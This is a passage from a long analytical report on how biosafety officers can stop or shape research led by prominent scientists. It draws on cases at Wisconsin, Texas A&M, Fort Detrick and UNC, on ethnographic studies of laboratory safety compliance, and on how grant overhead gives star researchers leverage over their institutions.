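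Such a log cannot show when workers saw a danger and said nothing, so someone has to ask them, preferably someone other than their employer. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, surveys workers every other year about their working conditions and how their workplace handles safety. In 2025 more than 40 percent believed that inadequate maintenance had made their workplace less safe. A similar survey of laboratory staff could ask whether they had wanted to stop an experiment in the past year, whether they did, and what happened to them afterwards.

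### What a mistaken stop costs

An officer who stops the centrifuge may later find that the seals are sound and no virus has escaped, after the group has lost a week. If the virus was meant for mice of a certain age, the group may have to kill those mice and breed or buy others. A student who planned a thesis chapter around the experiment may lose months. The delay hurts the student more than the professor, who has other projects, even though the student had no say in whether the registration was up to date.

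Whether a stop was reasonable depends on what the officer knew at the time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a week's pause costs the group $5,000 and that an infection would cost $500,000 in treatment, decontamination and lost work. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 percent chance of preventing an infection. Most pauses ordered under this rule will turn out to have been unnecessary, but an officer who waited until she was sure would stop work too rarely.

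She has reasons not to stop the centrifuge. If she stops it for nothing, she has to deal with an angry professor that afternoon. If she lets it run, probably nothing happens, and if someone does fall ill, it may be impossible to trace the infection to the centrifuge. Protection from retaliation therefore has to cover honest mistakes. Havinga and colleagues cite research on how organisations cope with the unexpected, which argues that it is essential to support people who stop work even when they turn out to be wrong.

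Stopping can also create hazards. The water crews disliked leaving a job after digging a hole, because an open hole endangers the public and a filled one has to be dug again. Similarly, a laboratory with infected animals still needs someone to feed them and dispose of their waste safely, and an order to stop all work could leave the animals without trained staff. A narrower order could prohibit new infections and use of the centrifuge, but let the group look after its animals and keep its cell cultures alive. The student would lose much less if the officer was wrong, and the professor would have fewer grounds for an appeal.

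## Cases in which senior investigators were stopped, and cases in which they were not

Universities rarely order a laboratory to stop work, but a few cases became public in enough detail to show who acted. In three of the five cases below, someone stopped the work for safety reasons. In the other two, prominent laboratories continued working after accidents, although the federal government later cut ties with the head of one laboratory for a different reason.

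### Gary Splitter at the University of Wisconsin

Gary Splitter was a tenured professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who studied *Brucella*, bacteria that mostly infect livestock but can cause fever, joint pain and fatigue in people. The veterinary news site dvm360 describes him as a 32-year veteran of high-risk research there. Two of his graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher put drug-resistant *Brucella* into mice without permission from the university or the federal government, according to UW-Madison's *Lab worker's illness wasn't from unauthorized experiments*.

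The American Veterinary Medical Association's *Wisconsin professor suspended for unauthorized research* (2010) gives the main dates. The university restricted Splitter's access to his Level 3 laboratory on December 12, 2008. On January 29, 2010, the provost, Paul DeLuca, wrote that the university had revoked his laboratory and research privileges for five years, starting from the date of the 2008 restriction. The investigations behind the decision took more than a year and a half. If they ended with the provost's letter, they began at least four months before the university restricted his access.

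According to dvm360, the ban covered projects above Biosafety Level 1, so Splitter may still have been free to work with harmless organisms.

The university concluded that Splitter had either known about the experiments or taken part in them. He told the Wisconsin State Journal that his students had done the experiments without his knowledge and that the university had failed to train them, calling the affair "a major meltdown by the university", according to Inside Higher Ed.

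Some evidence supports part of his complaint. The university paid a $40,000 fine, which dvm360 attributes to its failure to train faculty, staff and students in new federal rules. HuffPost attributes the fine to both the work with the strain and a breakdown in biosafety, and says NIH called the experiments a "major action violation". UW-Madison's *Reports find UW lab oversight weak* also describes wider problems with the university's supervision. But poor training by the university would not relieve an investigator of responsibility for what his own group did.

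Accounts also differ on the harm. At least two members of Splitter's staff caught brucellosis, and one had cysts in the brain. HuffPost reported that officials were unsure whether the unauthorized experiments had made a worker ill, while Bill Mellon, an associate dean, said the worker had not caught the resistant strain.

Splitter had also served on the university's biosafety committee from August 2003 to February 2006, where he helped review work on the 1918 influenza virus and tuberculosis. According to UW-Madison's *Suspended UW researcher served on biosafety panel*, federal regulators believed that his laboratory began breaking the rules during those years. Nobody submitted the experiments to the committee, so its other members could not have approved them and may not have known about them. News accounts do not make clear who first discovered the experiments, so the biosafety officer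 may have played a larger part than the provost's signature suggests.

### Unreported infections at Texas A&M

In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University fell seriously ill with brucellosis after an experiment at Biosafety Level 3. The university's *Brucella* investigator, Thomas Ficht, was well known in his field and had won two research awards, according to Scoop. NIH was paying the university between $284,000 and $363,000 a year for *Brucella* research alone.

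A second problem emerged within weeks, when a hospital telephoned Professor James Samuel and the university's biosafety officer on April 3, 2006, to say that three of Samuel's workers had tested positive for Q fever, a disease caused by another select agent. The campaigners who had first surveyed biosafety committees in 2004 obtained records of the call and described them in Sunshine Project's *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again (Q Fever)*.

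Federal rules required the university to report such incidents within seven days to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent programme. The university reported the *Brucella* infection in April 2007, a year after doctors confirmed it. By then the Sunshine Project had requested the university's records under the state's public information law. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the resulting documents exposed the case.

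The university's workers had tested positive for Q fever without falling ill, and an official said that its health policy at the time did not require it to report "mere exposure". Campus Safety's *Texas A&M under Investigation for Missing Disease Reports* reports that the official claimed the university told the CDC about the exposures once the policy changed in April 2007, and that CDC officials said they never received the reports. The CDC also disagreed that exposures were exempt. The university gave no reason for reporting the *Brucella* infection late, and had noted on the form that it should have reported it immediately.

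The CDC acted quickly once it knew. It suspended the *Brucella* work in April 2007 and extended the order to all select agents on June 30, according to Campus Safety's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* and CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). The first suspension came about fourteen months after the worker fell ill, and for nearly all of that time no one had told the agency anything.

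Investigators then spent days on campus. A Dallas Morning News report carried by the Sun Journal described signs that researchers had done high-containment experiments in rooms approved only for storage. In September the CDC published a long list of violations and kept the suspension in place until the university corrected them. It had threatened to withdraw the university's permission permanently, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, and the interim president, Eddie Davis, promised full cooperation. In February 2008 the university agreed to pay the federal government $1 million.

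The CDC's order stopped every select agent project at Texas A&M, including those of investigators who had nothing to do with either incident, and endangered a programme with an $18 million grant from the Department of Homeland Security. A local officer could have stopped just the laboratories concerned, but only with the university's backing.

The hospital's call shows that the biosafety officer knew about the Q fever results a year before the CDC's first order, but not what he did next. He may have urged his superiors to report the results and been overruled, or agreed with them that the policy did not require it, or not thought about the federal rule at all. Each possibility would point to a different weakness, and only the first would mean that he lacked enough authority.

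### The shutdown at Fort Detrick

The Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, an Army base in Maryland, studies Ebola and other diseases at Biosafety Level 4. It belongs to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, an NIH institute within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). On April 29, 2025, HHS halted all research there and allowed only essential staff to enter.

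In a statement to Wired, relayed by Gizmodo, NIH attributed the decision to "personnel issues involving contract staff" that had damaged the facility's safety culture. An anonymous HHS official told Fox News that one researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel and had since lost the job. The official also claimed that the facility's director, Connie Schmaljohn, had not immediately reported the incident to her superiors. NIAID's parent agencies put her on administrative leave. The claim that she delayed reporting comes from that one official, whose department put her on leave.

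A letter from Maryland members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), dates the incident to March 10, 2025, 50 days before the shutdown. An HHS spokesman said the department acted as soon as it found out. According to The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter hostile to much of the virology profession, Jeffrey Taubenberger discovered the violations on his first day as acting director of NIAID. If both accounts are right, news of the incident took most of those 50 days to leave the facility, and it came out because NIAID got a new acting director. Neither account mentions the facility's own safety officers.

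It is harder to establish when the shutdown ended than when it began. In their letter of March 18, 2026, the lawmakers treated the shutdown as over but asked when HHS had officially lifted it, how far research had resumed and what had happened to the 168 people who had worked at the laboratory. They also asked what the FBI had found, because Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told a Senate committee about an FBI investigation. That month, the local radio station WFMD described the laboratory as still largely inactive.

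NIAID had meanwhile moved the facility into a different division and was reportedly giving less priority to biodefence. *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana*, published by The DisInformation Chronicle, reports that in August 2025 NIH transferred Heinz Feldmann, a leading virologist from its Montana laboratory, to run the facility.

Gizmodo doubted the official explanation from the start because HHS was going through a chaotic restructuring. NOTUS reported that the government had fired NIH staff who worked on preventing laboratory leaks, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden concern for safety. Damaged protective equipment in a laboratory that handles Ebola would still justify an immediate halt under almost any rule. But the damage does not explain why the facility was largely idle nearly a year later, which could reflect slow progress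 in fixing the safety programme, a change in research priorities or both.

In an earlier case on the same base, the CDC suspended research on dangerous pathogens at a separate Army laboratory in 2019 after finding biosafety lapses (Williams, *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*). The CDC had let the laboratory resume full operations by the end of March 2020 (Roll Call, *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say*, 2020). By then the laboratory had a leading role in the government's research on Covid-19.

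### Yoshihiro Kawaoka's influenza laboratory

Yoshihiro Kawaoka, also at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is one of the world's best-known influenza researchers. In 2012 he published experiments in which an engineered virus carrying a protein from H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

In November 2013, a worker in his laboratory pricked a finger with a needle while handling an engineered H5N1 virus. The university reported the accident to NIH and quarantined the worker at home. NIH objected because the university had said it would use dedicated quarantine quarters for such an exposure. The university then changed its plan. The worker did not fall ill, and the laboratory continued its research.

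The second accident, in December 2019, became widely known in 2023, when Alison Young described it in USA Today. An air hose came loose from a trainee's protective hood during work with ferrets and an engineered H5N1 virus. The university released the trainee from quarantine after concluding that no exposure had occurred, and told NIH about the accident in February 2020. NIH's rules require an immediate report of a possible exposure at this level of containment. The university said that nobody had been exposed and that the public had not been at risk.

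The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the event counted as a possible exposure, and university employees made the initial judgement. That is a weakness in the reporting rule, whoever heads the laboratory. Nothing in this history shows that an officer asked for a pause and was overruled. A needle prick followed by quarantine may not justify closing any laboratory, and nobody has compared how Wisconsin handled similar accidents in the laboratories of less prominent scientists.

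The government did stop some of Kawaoka's experiments between the two accidents, but not because of the needle injury. In October 2014 it paused funding for research expected to make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, and a federal review later cleared his work to resume.

### Ralph Baric's coronavirus laboratory

The 2014 pause also affected Ralph Baric at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). His work contributed to Covid-19 vaccines and treatments and drew tens of millions of dollars in federal grants. In 2020, ProPublica reported that UNC had told NIH about 28 accidents with genetically engineered organisms since 2015, six of them involving laboratory-made coronaviruses. In one, an infected mouse bit a researcher. UNC withheld details such as the names of the viruses, and its coronavirus research continued.

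Local staff did some of their job in these cases, since NIH learned of the incidents because UNC reported them. It is unknown whether any officer or committee member wanted a laboratory to pause, and the reports would not necessarily record it.

Baric's work eventually stopped for a different reason. After President Trump's second term began, HHS removed him from his federal grants. UNC then put him on leave, barred him from his laboratory and opened its own review. The fullest account is a New York Times article, which Haslam quotes at length in *11 Seconds of UNC Silence*, published in a newsletter critical of the university. UNC reinstated him in January 2026 and sent NIH a four-page defence. In May, HHS suspended him from federal contracts and proposed to bar him from future grants. UNC put him on leave again and, within days, announced that he would retire. The Assembly, a North Carolina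 news outlet, reports that the dean and department chair praised his "pioneering life-saving treatments" in the announcement.

The removal from the grants first became public in *COVID Cover-Up* (2026), a partisan RealClearInvestigations article arguing that officials and virologists hid Baric's connections to research in Wuhan, where the pandemic began. It reports that UNC refused to cooperate with NIH officials, who believed that his research had led to the pandemic. The New York Times found that nobody had offered clear evidence that Baric's work helped start the pandemic, and reported that he denied training Wuhan scientists in the techniques Kennedy described. UNC says it has supported him since the first allegations in 2020, and it has helped pay for his legal defence.

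Several scientists regard the action as political. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) asked for clear evidence of serious wrongdoing and an investigation free of political influence before HHS barred him from funding. KFF Health News' *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026) describes similar fears among virologists after a series of arrests and public condemnations.

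Baric's case is therefore weak evidence about whether a safety officer can stop a star researcher. It does show how quickly a star's protection can weaken when the funder turns against him. UNC barred him from the laboratory after HHS took away his grants, and put him on leave a second time after HHS proposed to exclude him from all grants. The university may have feared for its other grants, had no work left for him to do, or taken the allegations seriously.

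### Where the stops came from

| Case | Who knew early on | Who stopped the work | Time from the event to the stop | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitter | Unclear | The university, with the final penalty from the provost | Unclear | Five-year ban and a $40,000 fine for the university |
| Texas A&M | For Q fever, the professor and the biosafety officer | The CDC | About 14 months for *Brucella* | Wider suspension and a $1 million payment |
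| Fort Detrick | The facility's director, according to an unnamed official | HHS and NIH | 50 days | Director on leave, facility reorganised |
| Kawaoka, 2013 | The laboratory and the university | Nobody | No stop | New quarantine plan after NIH objected |
| Kawaoka, 2019 | The laboratory and the university | Nobody | No stop | Report to NIH two months later |
| Baric | Not a stop over a laboratory accident | HHS cut off funding, UNC barred him from the laboratory | Does not apply | Reinstatement, second leave and retirement |

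The public record shows no biosafety officer acting alone to stop work in any of these cases. University leaders excluded Splitter, and the CDC, an outside agency, stopped research at Texas A&M. The order at Fort Detrick came from HHS, the facility's parent department, so it was more like a company's head office closing a plant than an outside regulator closing one. HHS could suspend the facility's director as well as its research, but the CDC could not have suspended a director at Texas A&M.

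Splitter's exclusion is the clearest evidence that a university can discipline a tenured scientist with decades of service. But federal rules covered the bacteria, federal authorities punished the university, and NIH condemned the experiments. No one can say whether the provost would have gone as far if the experiments had broken only a university rule.

The CDC had the authority it needed at Texas A&M, but for more than a year it lacked the information to use it. A regulator that relies on an institution to report accidents depends on the local people whose limited power it is supposed to make up for. A biosafety officer with little power over a professor can therefore still have a large effect by making sure the regulator receives a report. This works only if the officer is allowed to send the report or the officer's superiors do not block it.

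### The interventions that nobody hears about

All five cases became public because someone outside the laboratory pursued them or a government agency acted. Campaigners requested Texas A&M's records. Journalists used incident reports to reconstruct accidents at UNC and Wisconsin, and the Fort Detrick and Baric cases came to light through federal action and leaks to the press. If a biosafety officer had simply persuaded a professor to switch off a machine for a day, campaigners, journalists and agencies would have had nothing to find.

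Suppose, with invented figures, that officers raise serious concerns with 100 senior investigators. Ninety agree to pause until they have fixed the problem. The other ten resist, and half of those cases later reach the newspapers. Someone who studied only the newspapers would find five cases and conclude that officers always fail, even though 90 of the 100 investigators agreed to pause.

The bias can also run the other way. If an officer drops a complaint after a professor objects, and no accident follows, that failure leaves no public record either. We therefore can't tell from the published cases what proportion of the unpublished ones were successes. Inside Higher Ed calls a punishment like Splitter's extremely rare, which is probably true of formal bans, but we can't infer from this how common temporary or voluntary pauses are.

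Official counts have the same gap. According to a newspaper article on the website of the University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB), in 2007 the CDC had learned of only 15 exposures to select agents since the start of 2006, although about 350 facilities were allowed to use them. The low count could mean that accidents were rare, but Texas A&M's conduct makes it hard to dismiss the possibility that other institutions were also failing to report them.

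Accidents are also easier to find at public universities, such as Wisconsin, Texas A&M and UNC, because state law lets outsiders demand many of their records. Private universities mostly face no such law. Even so, when UNC received requests about the origins of Covid-19, it released more than 130,000 pages but withheld 5,205 documents under a state law that protects competitive research. In June 2026, North Carolina's supreme court declined to review the lawsuit over those documents (Weston, 2026, *State supreme court declined to review COVID-19 origin lawsuit targeting UNC-Chapel Hill*).

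Fame and politics also skew which cases become public. An accident with H5N1 or a coronavirus attracts more reporters than a similar accident with *Salmonella*, and few people would spend years seeking an unknown assistant professor's emails. Public cases will therefore involve many prominent scientists even if safety offices treat everyone alike.

A fairer sample would come from laboratories chosen at random from several universities, rather than from scandals. A researcher could collect every incident and concern over five years and interview both the officer and the investigator about each. The sample would then include successes, failures and cases in which nobody thought a stop was necessary. The researcher would have to promise confidentiality, because an officer who has just persuaded a professor to pause work has little reason to embarrass that professor in print.

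## How safety officers get researchers to comply

Newspapers don't report cases where an officer persuades a laboratory to fix a problem, so learning how officers do this requires observing them at work. Huising did so at Eastern, the university where biosafety officers lost a dispute over laboratory doors. For four months, she spent five days a week with the biosafety officers and the health physicists, who oversee radioactive materials. She collected waste, delivered supplies and inspected laboratories with them. She then returned several days a month for 22 months. In all, she conducted 61 formal interviews and noted 95 informal conversations.

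### Two groups with the same powers

Huising's comparison covered 71 laboratories that used both biological and radioactive materials, out of more than 500 research laboratories at Eastern. The safety groups for the two kinds of material had equivalent legal duties, and the head of each group chaired the committee that approved work with its materials. All the groups' staff had at least a bachelor's degree, most had a master's and a few had doctorates. The groups differed in how much routine work they kept for themselves.

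| | Biosafety officers | Health physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Group founded | 1977 | 1949 |
| Laboratories overseen across Eastern | Well over 200 | Well over 100 |
| Presence in laboratories | Once a year, for inspection and training | Two or three times a month |
| Waste, supplies and emergencies | Left to contractors, facilities staff and the laboratories | Handled by the group itself |
| Main contacts | Professors and each laboratory's safety contact | Students, technicians and postdoctoral researchers, as well as professors |
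| Complaints Huising recorded | 13 | 7 |
| Complaints that reached managers | 11 | 0 |

Huising argues that the health physicists gained authority by continuing to do the routine tasks themselves. She calls these tasks "scut work", a hospital term for chores that don't need a professional's expertise. Her argument departs from the general view among sociologists that professionals protect their status by passing such work to others.

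### What the health physicists gained from the chores

A health physicist who checks the sinks for contamination every two weeks also sees how people are working. One who had worked at Eastern for 40 years watched for tension at the benches, because groups close to a discovery or a publication made more mistakes and needed more visits. Safety staff knew which researchers they had to threaten and which they only had to tease in front of colleagues.

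The biosafety officers learned about laboratories mainly from research plans and published papers. They followed the science closely and hoped researchers would see them as peers, but they knew little about daily life in the laboratory. Researchers commonly hide food and drink in laboratories, where both are forbidden. A biosafety officer who found beer in a laboratory fridge during the holidays went straight to the professor and treated it as a serious matter. Health physicists who found such things spoke to the people in the room instead.

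Regular visits also let the health physicists do favours. At one biology department meeting, faculty and administrators spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire outside technicians and consultants to move their chemicals and biological materials to new laboratories. The biosafety officers would not move the materials themselves and did not trust graduate students to do it. The chair asked whether radioactive materials needed a second meeting, and the health physicist replied that he could settle it in less than five minutes. If the laboratories stopped using radioactive material two days before the move, his staff would check it, pack it, move it and set up the new rooms. Although he had just told several laboratories to suspend part of their work, a faculty member and the department's administrator thanked him afterwards for sticking up for them.

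The two groups also handled mistakes differently. A health physicist once found a contaminated needle in an ordinary waste bag. The researcher protested that she had done what her training taught her, and that the training was confusing. He listened for several minutes, promised to have the whole laboratory retrained, gave her a proper container, and told her to take the needles out of the bag herself. His colleagues retrained the group within a week, and no manager heard about it.

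The biosafety officers found similar faults at their annual inspections and issued formal reprimands. Researchers were angry because they did not know what to do. The rules differed for needles contaminated with chemicals, biological material or both, and when one new student asked an officer about a needle with both blood and radioactive material on it, the officer gave a wrong answer. The researchers complained to managers, who moved oversight of biological needles and broken glass from the biosafety officers to the health physicists. The health physicists accepted in exchange for more staff and money.

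### How managers used the complaints

Under its settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency, Eastern was supposed to shift responsibility for compliance from its specialists to the academic departments. Neither group of specialists openly objected, but both carried on as before and declined to write down what they knew. Huising (2014) explains in *The Erosion of Expert Control Through Censure Episodes* that managers in this position need experts to reveal the knowledge that makes them hard to replace.

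Researchers had complained about both the biosafety officers and the health physicists for years, but this mattered only after Eastern created coordinators and managers whose job included listening to them. When researchers asked how to set up a laboratory or what they could pour down the drain, managers required the biosafety officers to turn their advice into standard procedures and adapt it to suit the laboratories. Departments could then oversee much of the work without the biosafety officers. Because the health physicists settled every complaint in the laboratory, the managers had no reason to examine their methods.

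### Whether the visits explain the difference

The pattern of complaints is unlikely to be due to chance. All eleven complaints that reached managers concerned the biosafety officers. If complaints about either group had been equally likely to reach managers, this would have happened only about once in 2,000 times. That calculation treats the complaints as independent, which they probably were not, since managers already examining one biosafety procedure would have been more willing to hear about the next. Still, both groups faced complaints about closed doors and needle disposal, and on both subjects only the complaints about the biosafety officers reached managers.

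It is harder to show that the visits made the difference, because the health physicists also handled the purchase and delivery of radioactive material. Researchers received it from the same people who told them to lock it up, which gave the health physicists power that did not depend on friendliness. They also carried Geiger counters and could show someone on the spot that a container was contaminated. A biosafety officer has no comparable instrument for finding a virus on a bench. Huising argues that the known risks of the two kinds of material were not substantially different, but a fault can be easier to prove with one material than with another that is equally dangerous.

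The groups also had different histories. Huising traces their division of labour to the preferences and styles of their founders. Those founders may also have hired different kinds of staff, in which case the health physicists might have got on well with researchers even if they had visited less often. The health physicists also had 28 more years to become part of laboratory life.

Most importantly, Huising shows which group kept control of its work but does not show whose rules researchers followed more often. Before the new management system, the groups had different habits, but their recorded failures, accidents and problems did not differ. Those records may have missed a lot, since the health physicists often corrected faults without writing them down. A university could test the explanation by choosing half its biology laboratories at random for frequent visits, then sending inspectors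 who did not know which laboratories were chosen.

Frequent visits would also take much more staff time. Visiting 200 laboratories every two weeks means 100 visits a week, compared with about four for annual inspections, and many American biosafety staff work on biosafety only part-time. Huising leaves open whether the approach works between people of equal status. This matters for AI companies, where safety staff are often researchers themselves.

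### When helpfulness turns into leniency

One health physicist described the advantage of fixing a fault on the spot: "No one complains, there is no record," and the relationship stays good. But without a record, an officer must rely on memory to tell whether a laboratory has repeated a mistake, and a successor will not know. This matters because repeated mistakes were one of the grounds for suspending a laboratory's work under Eastern's list of sanctions. Huising advises professionals to manage their relations with clients in a way that keeps managers "out of their business". This protects expert judgement from interference, but a safety office needs those managers when a professor refuses to cooperate.

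Favours can also leave safety officers and researchers obliged to each other. When building work forced a demanding professor into a smaller space, the health physicists lent him their own basement laboratory and moved his equipment. In return he gave them information about his department and others, which one health physicist called invaluable. An officer might find it harder to report a professor who had become a useful source.

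Huising did not find that the health physicists became lenient. She reports that they rarely adapted the rules and mostly offered their labour. The most senior of them, for example, climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters. They also kept enforcing the rule about doors. But she does not count the faults they let pass, so she cannot rule out leniency. A reasonable safeguard would be to have a colleague who does not know the laboratory carry out the annual inspection.

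Helping researchers too much can also overwhelm the officer. In *From the Bench to Biosafety*, an article in Lab Manager magazine, Ramil describes moving from animal research into a safety office and wanting to write her former colleagues' procedures for them. She learned that if an officer does too much for one laboratory, others soon expect the same, so she began giving researchers templates and letting them do the work themselves.

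### Which rules bioscientists choose to follow

Officers also get researchers to follow some rules more easily than others. Silbey describes 33 safety practices that scientists followed reliably, selectively or mostly for show. Her account draws on a 17-month study of one laboratory, and *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) reports that study in full. The laboratory had 41 members under one principal investigator and studied cancer and blood diseases. Joelle Evans spent about two and a half days a week there and interviewed 30 people.

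Where the regulations gave no specific instructions, scientists had developed nine of the practices themselves, such as capping tubes quickly with two fingers to keep toxic vapour in. They followed three others mainly for inspections. For example, a senior scientist went round with a ruler before each inspection to check that the shelves were clear for 18 inches below the ceiling, as fire rules required, but the clutter gradually returned afterwards.

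Scientists could enforce one part of a safety rule more strictly than another, as they did with lentivirus. The laboratory's version of this gene-carrying virus could infect people, with unknown effects. Anyone about to use it had to put a sign on the door and announce it aloud, and everyone else in the room then had to wear a lab coat. Researchers strictly enforced the sign and the announcement, which they repeated if a colleague did not nod, but they were less strict about the coats. The warning helped everyone avoid a virus they could not see or smell, while a coat mainly protected its wearer.

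Lab coats had also become a warning to keep away, because experienced scientists put one on only for work they considered hazardous. Someone who wore a coat all day looked like a beginner. Senior colleagues teased newcomers that coats were "for when you are cold", and one doctoral student worried about spending her "political capital" on asking for a coat and glasses. An officer who insists on coats is therefore asking people to look inexperienced. The custom is also risky, because it pressures newcomers, who are least able to judge a hazard, to go without coats. The laboratory's senior scientist recognised this and made newcomers wear coats in the room where hazards were greatest.

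Reporting a spill could be embarrassing too. Safety staff who came to clean it up usually interrupted everyone's work and made the person who had called them look unable to cope, so scientists often cleaned up spills themselves. This may help explain why researchers at Eastern valued the health physicists, who would quietly help with minor spills. It also suggests that an office known mainly for closing rooms and writing reports will hear about fewer accidents.

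Evans and Silbey explain that scientists comply reliably when bodies, the environment, the experiment and trust are all at stake. This explanation is plausible but partly circular, because they relied on laboratory members' own views of what each practice protected, and someone who already takes a rule seriously can probably think of more reasons for it. A stronger test would have outsiders rate new rules on the four concerns before anyone observed whether scientists followed them.

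If the explanation is right, an officer should be able to get more cooperation by showing how a rule protects experiments as well as people. One researcher in the laboratory sprayed surfaces with ethanol partly to keep her cells sterile, so she probably needed little reminding from a safety officer. But a rule against blocking corridors doesn't protect experiments, so the officer may have to rely on inspections to enforce it.

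### One research group and possibly one university

These studies are not independent of one another. Silbey wrote the laboratory study with Evans, the study of inspection records with Basbug and colleagues, and the account of Eastern's sanctions with Huising. Huising thanks Silbey and Ayn Cavicchi, a co-author of the inspection study, in her study of the two safety groups, and Evans and Silbey thank Huising and Cavicchi in the laboratory study.

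The studies may also all come from a single university. Basbug and colleagues studied a large research university in the eastern United States, Huising calls hers "Eastern", and Evans and Silbey use "Eastern" as a pseudonym for the state whose health department regulates the laboratory they studied. Without the real names, we can't be sure, but if the university is the same, its peculiarities could have affected all the findings. The studies used inspection counts, fieldwork with officers and observation at the bench, and these methods could have produced conflicting results. Their agreement therefore gives the findings some support, but less than agreement between separate teams at separate universities would.

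*Making sense of safety*, a University of Alabama interview study of scientists who ran active laboratories, found that they understood safety programmes through a professional identity formed during their education. This gives a little support to the idea that researchers judge rules as scientists first, but it does not show whether frequent visits or favours increase compliance.

### Research careers, compliance careers and certification

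If researchers judge safety rules as scientists, they might listen more readily to an officer who used to be one. Ramil, a former researcher, is convinced that they do. She writes that her former colleagues trusted her requests to be practical because she had "been there". She could guess which shortcuts people would take under pressure, and her experience of producing viruses helped her review plans to use them. Still, not everyone welcomed her inspection findings. When she started, she had not heard of the main federal rule on protecting workers from infected blood, and she also damaged her credibility by complaining about the safety department to her old laboratory friends.

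David Gillum began learning the job as a graduate student in environmental health, when he compiled safety manuals and inspection checklists for his university's biosafety officer. In Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that officers learn most of what they need by doing the work. At the University of New Hampshire, he spent many hours finding out how the plumbing, locks and power supply of a high-containment laboratory worked, so when a steam pipe burst, he knew how to shut it off quickly. In another case, a researcher had left part of a plague project off the registration forms, and the omission emerged only when a review committee asked questions. An officer who had read hundreds of forms might have thought to ask those questions, just as a former researcher might.

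Ramil and Gillum were describing their own careers, so their accounts show how an officer's background can help, but not whether former researchers get better compliance than other officers. At Eastern, biosafety officers read scientific journals and talked to researchers about new findings, yet this did not give them authority. The health physicists there, some of whom had doctorates, did little to display their expertise. Knowing the science was evidently not enough, but Huising did not compare officers who had run experiments with those who had not.

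The evidence on certification has a similar gap. At Eastern, all the officers in both groups either had professional accreditation, which required at least six years of responsible professional experience, or were working towards it. The biosafety officers still lost much of their work. Gillum describes a long debate between officers who consider experience essential and others who think nobody is fully competent without passing a test. Certification may still help an institution avoid hiring someone who doesn't know the rules, but that doesn't mean it helps officers persuade professors to follow them.

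In *Biosafety Needs to Redefine Itself as a Science* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2023), Antony Schwartz, Andrea Vogel and Mary Brock argue that institutions treat biosafety mainly as compliance and therefore give officers too little time and money to study hazards. For example, laboratories commonly assume that cells take up all lentivirus particles within 72 hours and relax their precautions afterwards, but researchers still need to check whether this holds for newer modifications. Studies of how long different containers and materials need in an autoclave, a steam steriliser, could also shorten a routine task without making it less safe. Gillum and Kathleen Vogel made a related case three years later in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*.

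Such research could have helped Eastern's officers in the dispute over doors, when they could cite only their professional judgement. It might have shown that the rule was necessary, or that the officers should drop it before researchers forced them to. But Schwartz and colleagues give no data on compliance, and officers who spent more time on research might spend less in other people's laboratories.

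A university with several officers could test whether an officer's research background matters by rotating former researchers and other officers through the same laboratories. It should measure how quickly faults are fixed and whether they return. Counting reported faults would be misleading, because a former researcher might spot more of them or let more of them pass.

### Whose job scientists think it is

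Most scientists already accept some responsibility for biological risk, so officers do not have to persuade them of it. Greene, Relman and Palmer (*Unmet Expectations*, 2025) surveyed life scientists at one prestigious American university in early 2022 and analysed 127 responses. They randomly assigned most participants to questions about laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of materials, or published information that others could use to cause harm. At least 71 percent of each group agreed that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider the risk. Faculty strongly agreed that considering it was also part of their formal job, while students, postdoctoral researchers and staff were more divided.

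Their behaviour fell short of these beliefs. Respondents said how often a typical scientist in their field should think about the risk, and how often they thought about it themselves. The table shows how many thought about it at least as often as they said a typical scientist should.

| Risk | Faculty | Non-faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
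| Harmful use of published information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

Across the three risks, 8 of 19 faculty members and 9 of 65 others met their own standard. The faculty numbers are far too small for firm conclusions about any one risk. Everyone was also reporting their own behaviour, and people who think about a risk may not fix it. A professor can feel responsible for safety and still leave an inspector's findings to a student, as some of the investigators in the inspection study did.

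About 47 percent of those invited did not reply, and Greene and colleagues suspect that these people cared less about the subject than those who replied. Most participants worked at Biosafety Level 2 or below, and the researchers warn against applying the results to other institutions. They did not ask whether participants would follow an officer's instructions.

The answers suggest where an officer's attention might help. Most participants thought career pressures discouraged scientists from considering these risks, and only seven thought they encouraged it. Seventy percent of those asked about accidents had received training on them, yet the most common answer about how often accidents came up at laboratory meetings was "never or almost never". The people least sure that risk was part of their job were mostly those doing the daily work at the bench. Eastern's health physicists talked to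 these people every couple of weeks, while its biosafety officers preferred to talk to their professors.

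## How grants and job offers give star researchers leverage

Even a biosafety officer who has the support of everyone working in the lab may have to confront a professor whose grants help pay for the building. A US federal research grant covers direct costs, which are the project's own salaries, supplies and equipment, and indirect costs, or overhead, which many projects share, such as buildings, heating, administrators and regulatory compliance. The university formally holds the grant, but a professor who moves to another university can usually take it along if both universities and the agency agree.

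### What one laboratory brings in

Each university negotiates an overhead rate with the government. A laboratory that spends $2 million a year on eligible direct costs would bring the university another $1.1 million at a rate of 55 percent, or $300,000 at 15 percent.

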